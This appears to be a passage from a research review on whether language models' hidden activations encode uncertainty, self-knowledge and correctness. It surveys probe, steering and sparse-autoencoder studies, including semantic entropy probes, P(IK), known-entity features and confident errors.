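Han and colleagues also intervened on the neurons and report that this changed the semantic uncertainty of the generated answers. This is stronger evidence than decoding because it suggests the model's output depends on these neurons. But many interventions that have nothing to do with meaning also change semantic entropy. Temperature, for example, acts on every token in the same way, whether the token affects the meaning or only the wording. If a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.9 and another, with a different meaning, 0.1, doubling the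 temperature changes these to 0.75 and 0.25 and raises semantic entropy from 0.33 to 0.56 nats.

An intervention specific to meaning would change the model's choice between Paris and Lyon but not its choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Testing this requires measuring token entropy at both kinds of choice and, as a control, making equally large changes to random coordinates.

### Semantic entropy or accuracy as the training target

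A common alternative is to train a probe directly on whether the model's answers are correct. Kossen and colleagues compared such accuracy probes with semantic entropy probes, using the same type of classifier and the same number of training examples. They scored both kinds of probe on how well they predicted wrong answers, even though only the accuracy probes were trained on correctness labels.

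When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, accuracy probes and semantic entropy probes performed about equally well. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of semantic entropy probes, where a point is 0.01. When each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the others, semantic entropy probes did better for every model, by 10.5 points for Mistral-7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama-2-7B and 6.2 for Llama-3-70B. For Llama-2-70B, the advantage was 7.9 points with short answers and 2.2 with long answers. Sampling ten answers and computing semantic entropy directly still predicted errors better than either probe.

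Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons why semantic entropy probes transfer better to new datasets than accuracy probes. First, the hidden state may contain a clearer signal of semantic entropy than of correctness, because semantic entropy is a property of the model's own behaviour, while correctness also depends on the outside world. Their finding that probes predicted semantic entropy more accurately than correctness supports this. Second, accuracy probes may learn shortcuts that don't help on a new dataset, such as recognising a subject on which the model does badly.

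The accuracy labels are also noisier than the semantic entropy labels, because each depends on a single answer rather than ten samples. For short answers, the accuracy labels came from a word-overlap score, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better labels. The advantage was particularly large on BioASQ, where a probe that predicted low semantic entropy for yes/no questions might also predict correctness fairly well, because a guess is often right.

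Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used better accuracy labels in a more recent comparison, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They had a language model judge the answers of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B, and trained both kinds of probe on the same questions, using hidden states from the end of the prompt. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers.

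| Dataset | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy from ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.702 |

Correctness was the better target on two datasets and equally good on the third. The difference depended on the model. On TriviaQA, the correctness probe led by 0.109 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.004 for Gemma-3-4B. Each test set had about 150 questions, so small differences are weak evidence that one target is better.

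Phillips and colleagues also combined the two probes' outputs. Averaged over the four models, the combination improved on the correctness probe alone by about 0.02 on TriviaQA, 0.01 on BioASQ and less than 0.01 on MedicalQA, so the semantic entropy probe added little information about errors. But every test question came from the same dataset as the training questions, so these results don't test the advantage that Kossen and colleagues found on new datasets.

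### What drives probe performance and transfer

Studies of probes often change the input features, labels, prompts and classifier at once. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, varied these choices separately. They tested 19 kinds of input on seven datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They trained every probe to predict whether an answer was correct.

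The classifier mattered little when the input was a full hidden state. Small neural networks improved on a linear probe mainly when the input was weak, and they generally did worse on new datasets. About 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to reach most of the performance. The prompt mattered more. Asking for one sentence of reasoning before the answer usually made errors harder to predict than asking for the answer alone.

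Probes trained on labels from a language model's judgements consistently outperformed those trained on labels from word overlap. The evaluation also used the language model's judgements, which favours the first group, but a human check of 100 answers per dataset supports using them. The human agreed with the language model on 98% of labels for TriviaQA, 94% for SciQ and 97% for PopQA. Agreement with ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap score, was 85%, 55% and 95%.

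The best input depended on how different the test questions were from the training questions. Srey and colleagues grouped the datasets by format (short answer, yes/no and multiple choice), then tested transfer within and between formats. The first column of results below shows averages over all five models, and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
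|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's final hidden state | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Average token entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Internal variance consists of three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the average token entropy. It was worse than the full hidden state on familiar questions but much better on a new format. A probe with only three inputs has less opportunity to learn features of a particular dataset. Token entropy alone did worse than chance on new datasets, so the rule learned on one dataset tended to rank answers in the wrong order on another. Gemma-3-12B showed the same general pattern, but the ranking of the individual inputs changed considerably.

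*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) also found that correctness probes on hidden states transfer poorly. Their AUROC fell from 0.87 on familiar data to 0.62 on new data. The AUROC of HeadEntropy, a probe that uses attention heads instead, fell from 0.87 to 0.74.

These results support the 2024 claim that accuracy probes can lose much of their value on new data. They don't show the other half of that claim, that semantic entropy is a better target, because Srey and colleagues did not train any probes on it. They used semantic entropy, computed from five samples, only as a baseline in a test on individual claims from longer texts about subjects such as books, cities and films. Its average AUROC was 0.67 for Qwen-3-8B and 0.63 for both Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, while probes trained on the final hidden states of short benchmark answers scored 0.55 to 0.59. Measuring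 semantic entropy directly therefore worked better on these texts than a correctness probe, but a probe that predicts semantic entropy could still fail in a new setting.

The later study's results within a single format give some reason to doubt the size of the advantage that Kossen and colleagues found for semantic entropy in 2024. Kossen and colleagues tested transfer between sets of factual questions, most of which had short open answers. In the later study, the hidden-state probe's score fell only slightly on a new dataset of the same format, which leaves less room for semantic entropy to improve on it. This evidence is only indirect, because the two studies used different models, layers and datasets.

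Neither Phillips and colleagues nor Srey and colleagues compared the two targets on unfamiliar data, so the advantage reported in 2024 remains unconfirmed under matched conditions. A direct test would train both kinds of probe on the same hidden states and compare them on new datasets and formats. Each accuracy label should be the share of ten sampled answers that are correct, so that both targets use the same number of answers.

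## Do activations show whether the model knows the answer before it writes one?

A hidden state at the end of a factual question can be used to predict fairly well whether the model's answer will be right. Some models also have features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names, and changing these features can make the model refuse to answer or invent a fact. It is less certain that any of these signals concerns the particular fact in question, because most of the results would look much the same if the activations held only an estimate of how well known the subject is.

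### P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know". This is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly when it samples at temperature 1. Unlike P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, P(IK) is estimated from the question alone.

The models were Anthropic's own, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each had an extra output, attached to the last token of the question, that was trained to predict how often the model would answer correctly. To create the training data, each model wrote 30 answers to every question. If 20 of them were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The best single prediction for those 30 copies is 20/30, or 0.67, which is the fraction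 of the model's answers that were right.

Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with this output, whereas a linear probe leaves the model unchanged. Their results show that a model can learn to predict its own success, but the fine-tuning may have created an estimate that the original hidden states did not contain.

The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model. The first version was trained only on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, and the second on all the listed tasks except GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

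| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained on trivia transferred weakly to tasks other than arithmetic. Its probabilities on new tasks were poorly calibrated and mostly too low. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly every question, whether or not the model could answer it.

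P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant information, although the training questions came without any. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. On GSM8K, including more of a correct hint generally raised P(IK) further. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower values than correct ones, and hints taken from other problems reduced P(IK), so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the increase.

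### A direction for the coming answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a similar signal without changing the models. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer at temperature 0, and marked the answer right or wrong. The direction w is the difference in means, pointing from wrong answers to right ones. The score of a new question is its position along w, measured from the midpoint μ of the two means:

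score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1. To choose a layer for each model, they used 10,000 TriviaQA questions that they left out of the later tests. The AUROC was low in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was usually between the middle and the end. The method needs little data because it only computes two averages. A direction computed from 2,560 questions worked as well as one computed from 48,540.

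The main test was whether a direction from TriviaQA would work on five other datasets. Three each asked for one kind of fact: a city's country, a notable person's year of birth, or the country that won a given Olympic event. The other two were a set of simple sums and GSM8K.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the direction with two baselines, the model's stated confidence (from 0 to 100%) and a classifier that predicted the model's success from an embedding of the question (a vector that summarises its text) made by a separate OpenAI model. The classifier was trained on the same labels as the direction but had no access to the tested model's activations. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six models, with the range for the direction.

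| Test questions | Direction | Lowest and highest | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.59–0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. A method can therefore score well on familiar kinds of question without using the model's activations, so the evidence for an internal signal has to come from transfer to new datasets. On the four new datasets other than GSM8K, the direction beat both baselines in 22 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions were Qwen on Olympic medals, where the text classifier scored 0.622 and the direction 0.586, and Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums,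 where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the direction 0.835.

Stated confidence was a weak baseline for some of the models. The AUROC of Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence was within 0.002 of chance on four of the six datasets, which would happen if the model gave nearly the same number every time. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

The paper summarises its results as a failure to generalise to mathematical reasoning, but simple sums are an exception. P(IK) also transfers well from trivia to arithmetic and poorly to GSM8K. Word problems take several steps that the model hasn't carried out by the end of the question, which may be why a signal learned from recalling facts doesn't help. A direction trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so the hidden states can be used to predict success on word problems, but along a different direction from the one for trivia. That direction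 may reflect features of the dataset, such as problem length, more than any estimate of success.

Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The questions that drew this reply lay further towards the "wrong" end of the direction than questions the model tried to answer and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues infer that the direction also reflects confidence. However, they had counted these replies as wrong answers when computing the direction, so the replies helped to define its "wrong" end. Leaving them out of the training data would have been better. The study also included no steering, so it doesn't show that the direction causes a model to abstain.

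### Features for known and unknown names

Steering experiments on a related signal come from work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Each feature j has a fixed direction dⱼ, and its activation aⱼ is zero on most tokens. The vector b is the same for every hidden state. The network learns the dictionary without labels, and researchers then search it for features that respond to the property they are studying.

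In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched for features that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

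For each of the four types of name, they scored every feature by the share of known names on which it was active at the last token, minus the share for unknown names. They picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types as the "known" feature, and found the "unknown" feature the same way with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature is active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men".

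To steer with a feature, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of its direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and at the markers that follow the user's question:

h′ = h + α·dⱼ

Adding the "unknown" feature to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the feature could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when the model's weights were changed so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice the length of the hidden state, so the comparison with ten random features at the same strength is needed to check whether size alone explains the effects. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B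 and Llama 3.1 8B.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the activations of the base models, which had not been trained to refuse questions. The chat model's refusals seem to depend on a distinction that existed before it learned to refuse.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts. In Gemma 2 2B, attention heads in later layers copy information from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known ones. This makes the steering result harder to interpret. A model steered towards "unknown" may refuse because it represents the name as unfamiliar, or because it can no longer retrieve the fact.

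### A refusal that is on by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a similar mechanism. The researchers traced how features influence one another while the model processes a single prompt. They found that features for the assistant's role in a conversation directly activate features for being unable to answer, so the model tends to decline by default. Features for names in general also activate features for an unknown name. When the question mentions someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress both the "unable to answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers.

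This arrangement explains how a model can decline to discuss a name that never appeared in its training data. Nothing switches the refusal off, so the model doesn't have to recognise the name as unknown. Intervening on the features for known and unknown answers made Claude behave as if it knew things it didn't, or the reverse.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The researchers traced how the model invented an answer when asked about a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not name a paper he had written. They leave open whether the circuit reflects deeper self-knowledge or only a plausible guess, based on the name, about what the model is likely to know. They selected prompts on which the tracing method worked, so the evidence doesn't show how often invented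 answers arise this way.

### What a P(IK) probe reads

A P(IK) probe might detect a separate estimate of confidence, or it might read the process that produces the answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the network that each depends on. They trained linear P(IK) probes on eight Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and sampled 32 answers per question. The probes used the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question.

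The main method was causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model on the same question. The first is an ordinary, "clean" run. In the second, "corrupted" run, zeros replace the input vectors for the subject's name. The third repeats the corrupted run but puts back one hidden state from the clean run. If this restores the right answer, that hidden state carried information needed for the answer.

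Let m be the probability of the correct answer's first token and p the output of the probe. If the same parts of the network determine both, restoring a hidden state should bring them back by the same proportion:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose that corrupting the name lowers m from 0.8 to 0.2 and p from 0.9 to 0.3. If a restoration brings p halfway back, to 0.6, then m should also return halfway, to 0.5. On a sample of 100 factual questions, this rule predicted m with an R² above 0.6 in most cases. Teplica and colleagues also switched off single attention and feed-forward steps. The resulting changes in p predicted the drop in accuracy less well, with a median R² of 0.33, but still better than chance for 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that, for recall questions, confidence comes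 mainly from the process of answering and not from a separate calculation.

The choice of layer weakens this conclusion, because a last-layer probe would respond to many of the same restorations even if it only approximated token entropy. A probe in a middle layer, where the direction found by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues already works, would be a better test. The method is also too coarse to separate two quantities that pass through the same layer and token position along different directions.

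Restoring a hidden state sometimes moved the probe's confidence and the probability of the correct answer in opposite directions. For the question of who owns Google Street View, restoring the hidden state at "Google" increased the probe's confidence but made the correct answer, "Google", less likely. This was common when the answer appeared in the question. Teplica and colleagues excluded questions to which the model gave the correct first token a probability of 5% or less, so the causal tracing doesn't cover confident mistakes, where an estimate of confidence and the ability to answer correctly would differ most.

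### The model's own knowledge or general difficulty

A signal could predict whether a model will answer correctly by estimating how hard the question is for language models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. They compared the 650 TriviaQA questions that only A got right with the 826 that only B got right.

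| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model had a higher P(IK) on the questions it could answer, so the estimate contains some information about the particular model, but the differences are only 0.055 and 0.068. A perfect estimate would produce much larger differences, because each model got every question in one column right and every question in the other wrong.

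Another test is to predict one model's errors from a different model's activations. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on Llama-2-7B's hidden states at the end of a prompt. The network predicted whether the response would be faithful or invented, with an average accuracy of 84.3% over 15 types of task. Like P(IK), it transferred poorly between tasks. A version trained on translation was right about only 37.5% of question-answering prompts.

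They then used hidden states from Mistral-7B to predict Llama's failures. Prediction accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.0% on question answering and from 76.9% to 73.1% on translation. Mistral's hidden states therefore contain most of the information that predicts Llama's failures. That information isn't necessarily about difficulty, because two models trained on similar text tend to know the same facts. Mistral's hidden states are still a more demanding baseline than the text embeddings in *No Answer Needed*, since they come from a similar kind of model. To show self-knowledge convincingly, the model's own activations would need a larger advantage, preferably on questions where the two models disagree.

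### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

"The model knows the answer" can mean that the name in the question is familiar, that the model can retrieve the requested fact, or that its answer is likely to be right. These usually go together, but not always:

| Question | Familiar name | Fact available | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of LeBron James | Yes | Yes | High |
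| Birthplace of an invented player | No | No | Near 0 |
| A paper by someone the model has only heard of | Yes | No | Low |
| A yes/no question about an unknown person | No | No | About 0.5 |

P(IK) and the direction from *No Answer Needed* are both meant to estimate expected accuracy, which guessing can raise. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked a number at random would be right about three quarters of the time, even if it didn't know what a composite number is.

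The features that Ferrando and colleagues found are closer to familiarity with a name than to knowledge of a particular fact. The "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan", although a model could probably still work out who is meant. A transformer also reads from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of a name can't depend on later words. The features at a person's name are identical whether the next words are "was born in" or "studied at". They can indicate how much the model knows about the person, but not whether it knows the fact needed to complete the sentence. The study also discarded names that the model knew only a little about, which excluded many of the cases that would distinguish familiarity from knowledge of a fact.

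At the end of the question, a hidden state can combine the name with the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2B, an older chat model, whose activation just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the feature is active where something is undisclosed or still under investigation, which suggests that it represents missing information in general. But the test questions covered both famous and obscure names, so the feature could have predicted errors by responding to how obscure the name was.

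The same explanation fits much of the transfer in *No Answer Needed*. Birth-year questions differ only in the person and city questions only in the city, so an estimate of fame would predict success on both. It would help less with Olympic medals, where the model needs the result of one event in one year, and the direction did worse there. Simple sums contain no names, so familiarity with a name can't explain the transfer to them, although common numbers might play a similar role. One of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers gave 1892 instead of 1882 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*. His name is familiar, and the direction placed the question among those the model was most likely to get right. Such an error may also come from recalling a wrong date with confidence, which is a different failure from lacking the fact.

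A fairer test would compare questions about the same person. Suppose a model can recall where one scientist was born but not where she studied, and can recall where another, equally well-known scientist studied but not where she was born. Neither the person nor the type of fact predicts which of the four answers will be right. If a direction in the activations at the end of the question still predicted this, it would have to contain information about the fact itself.

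## Is being uncertain represented differently from being wrong?

Confident errors and hesitant correct answers make it possible to distinguish uncertainty from correctness. On most question sets, wrong answers tend to come with higher entropy, so a probe that detects only uncertainty can look like an error detector until it is tested on confident errors. Studies of such cases find that activations contain some information about errors that the model's output lacks. The amount depends heavily on the kind of error, and no signal found so far works on every kind.

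### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model may be confidently wrong because it has learned a falsehood. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude these cases and study only errors on questions the model can answer correctly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 0.5. For each model, they kept the questions it got right every time, about two thirds of TriviaQA and one third of Natural Questions, another set of factual questions.

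They then put a different instruction before the same questions. Some instructions asked for accurate answers, and others imitated an ordinary user asking for help. The models now got 4% to 14% of the questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had earlier named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful responses. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may account for some of the errors.

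To find the confident errors, the researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between this probability and that of the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold t that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for this. With the natural proportions, errors would be rare, so the best threshold would be lower and more errors would count as confident.

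By this definition, 9% to 43% of the errors were confident, depending on the model, dataset and measure. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, 39.6% of errors were confident by token probability and 20.0% by semantic entropy. Errors were uncommon, however. Mistral got about 9% of the answerable questions wrong with realistic prompts, so confident errors by token probability made up just under 4% of its answers to those questions.

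*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a similar range of 10% to 40% with two other prompts. It also finds that many correct answers have low certainty. The problem doesn't disappear in larger models, since Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more. Instruction tuning made it worse. With one of the prompts, about a fifth of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of Mistral-Instruct's errors had one of at least 0.9.

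Confident errors also recur on the same questions under different prompts. *HACK* measured the overlap between two prompts for Mistral on Natural Questions, dividing the number of questions with confident errors under both prompts by the number with confident errors under either. When token probability was the measure of confidence, the overlap was 40.6%, compared with 13.6% for random sets of errors of the same size.

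The test for knowledge and the measure of certainty use different prompts, so together they don't show that the model represents the right answer while it confidently gives the wrong one. The model could answer "polar bear" with high certainty after one prompt and "Arctic fox" with high certainty after another, without representing both answers at once.

A steering experiment gives some evidence that the right answer remains available when a model answers wrongly. Simhi and colleagues shifted the outputs of 48 attention heads along the difference between their mean outputs for right and wrong answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on TriviaQA questions the model could answer, and 5% to 7% of errors on questions it had always got wrong. The experiment did not look at confident errors separately.

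### Features for uncertainty and features for error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, searched for the two signals inside Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with sparse autoencoders. They used 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, half to find features and half to test them. Their measure of uncertainty was the entropy over the four answer letters. They sorted the questions into four groups and left out the middle half of the entropy range:

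| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of entropy | A: confident and right | B: confident and wrong |
| Highest quarter of entropy | C: uncertain and right | D: uncertain and wrong |

C and A differ in uncertainty but contain only right answers, while B and A differ in correctness but contain only confident answers. The researchers tested whether each feature in every layer was more active in C than in A, and whether it was more active in B than in A. They called a feature "confounded" if it passed both tests.

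| Group of features | More active in | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | C than A | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | B than A | 255 | 3,778 |
| Confounded | C than A, and B than A | 102 | 934 |

Patel and colleagues then set features to zero at the last token of the prompt and measured the effect on accuracy and entropy. To keep the rest of the hidden state intact, they added only the resulting change in the autoencoder's reconstruction to it. They tested up to five features per layer from each group, choosing those with the largest differences between the groups of questions.

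Suppressing a single pure uncertainty feature at layer 31 of Llama's 32 layers lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. In Gemma, suppressing the most damaging one, also in a late layer, lowered it by 8.7 points. Pure incorrectness features had little effect on average. In Llama, 68% of the 137 tested left accuracy nearly unchanged when suppressed, and the average change was −0.03 points. In Gemma, only 42% of 195 had no effect on accuracy, but the average change was −0.01 points.

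Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty features are essential to the model and that incorrectness features are inert, but the first claim is too strong for uncertainty features as a group. In Llama, 63 of the 160 uncertainty features tested could be suppressed one at a time without lowering accuracy, and suppressing all 63 together reduced entropy by 0.38 nats with minimal change in accuracy. The loss in accuracy came mainly from suppressing features in late layers. A feature at layer 31 acts almost directly on the scores of the four answer letters, so removing it can change the chosen letter whatever the feature represents.

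The comparison is also between strong uncertainty features and weak incorrectness features. The gap between uncertain and confident answers exceeded six standard deviations for some uncertainty features, while the gap between wrong and right answers was always below 0.8 for incorrectness features. The strongest uncertainty features were in the last third of the network, where entropy is easy to decode. Zeroing a feature that is barely active will do little even if the model uses it. A fairer test would match the two groups for layer and activation strength.

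Some of the incorrectness features may be unrelated to errors. The study tested thousands of features at a significance level of 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests, so some will have passed by chance, and these would be inert.

"Pure" also means only that a feature failed one of the two tests. When Patel and colleagues brought back the middle half of the questions by splitting at the median entropy, only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features and 16.4% of Gemma's stayed in that group. Most of the others became confounded, meaning they also responded to uncertainty. The confounded group grew 4.6-fold in Llama and 2.9-fold in Gemma.

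Part of that growth may come from the design. Wrong answers in the confident half probably have slightly higher entropy than right ones, so a feature that responds only to uncertainty can be more active in B than in A. The narrower quarters reduce this problem but don't remove it, so some confounded features may be ordinary uncertainty features. Matching B and A exactly on entropy would test this. Group D, which neither comparison uses, could also help, because a real error feature should be more active in D than in C as well.

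### Less entropy, nearly the same accuracy

Suppressing confounded features produced the study's largest effect on entropy. Patel and colleagues first suppressed each feature alone to find those whose suppression reduced entropy without lowering accuracy, then suppressed those features together on the test questions.

| | Accuracy | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 61.91% | 0.824 |
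| Llama-3.1-8B, 55 confounded features suppressed | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random features suppressed | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unchanged | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 39 confounded features suppressed | 67.85% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-9B, random features suppressed | 67.63% | 0.528 |

In Llama, entropy fell by 75%, and the model got about 77 more questions right out of roughly 7,000. Gemma got about 14 more right. The same features also reduced entropy and slightly raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and on RACE, a reading test.

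The paper describes confounded features as detrimental to the model, but this applies only to those that passed the screening. Selecting features only for lower entropy kept 86 of Llama's 102, and suppressing these together lowered accuracy by 10.8 points and made many answers more confident and wrong.

This is good evidence that entropy and accuracy can change separately, but that could happen even if the model doesn't represent them separately. Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy without changing which option is most likely. The suppressed features may simply control how much probability the model puts on its top letter, much as entropy neurons do in the last layer. Showing that a separate signal for error exists would require an intervention with the opposite effect, one that changes accuracy substantially but leaves entropy the same.

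### Misconceptions on TruthfulQA

Probes on TruthfulQA seem to find the error signal that the pure incorrectness features lack. *The Confidence Manifold* studied 11 models from the GPT-2, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model read a right and a wrong answer from the dataset for every question, and a linear probe used the hidden state at the last token of each answer to distinguish right from wrong. In one comparison, probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 and semantic entropy had 0.58. In another, on four models, probes had 0.80 to 0.94 and semantic entropy had 0.55 to 0.60.

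The low score for semantic entropy is partly due to the small number of samples. If a model gives an alternative answer a probability of 0.1, five samples will miss it 59% of the time and ten will miss it 35% of the time. The study also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and cut off unlikely tokens, which makes alternatives rarer. More samples would probably raise the score somewhat, but they wouldn't help when the model gives nearly all its probability to a misconception, which happens often on TruthfulQA.

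The two methods also use answers from different sources. Semantic entropy is calculated from answers that the model generates, while the probe is trained on labelled answers that someone else has written and then applied to others of the same kind. Better results from the probe therefore don't show that it would detect the model's own errors.

The probe may detect misconceptions rather than errors. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are mostly popular beliefs, so the probe could do well even if the hidden state only represented whether a belief is popular. The study rules out answer length as an explanation, because a probe given only the length scored 0.54. It also rules out exact wording, because a probe tested on new paraphrases of the answers scored 0.926. But a paraphrased misconception is still a misconception, so the paraphrase test can't distinguish detecting misconceptions from detecting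 errors.

Tests on other datasets suggest that the signal separating right from wrong answers is specific to each dataset. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on two other question sets, SciQ and CommonsenseQA, and a fact-checking set, FEVER. They scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a collection of invented answers, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. New probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98, so the activations do contain a signal that separates its right and wrong answers, but the probes trained on TruthfulQA don't detect it.

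When the researchers trained probes on several datasets together and tested them on one they had left out, the average score rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five instruction-tuned models but barely improved for the GPT-2 models. The larger models may therefore have a shared component that training on one dataset doesn't isolate, although the probes could also be combining several narrower signals.

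The direction influences what a model writes. Steering Qwen2-7B-Instruct both ways along it moved the error rate on unseen TruthfulQA questions between 0.52 and 0.61, while steering along a random direction moved it by less than one percentage point. Because the test questions came from the same dataset, a direction that represents popular beliefs would also explain this result.

### Errors that look like correct recall

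Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, report that some errors are hard to find in the activations. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, and grouped the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. They measured this by blocking attention to the name and recording how far the next-token distribution moved. They called an error "associated" if the distribution moved further than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

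In the paper's example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". This is an associated error, because the answer is wrong but draws on Obama's strong links with Chicago. If the model completes the same sentence about an obscure person with "Portland", it is guessing without any such association, so the error is unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

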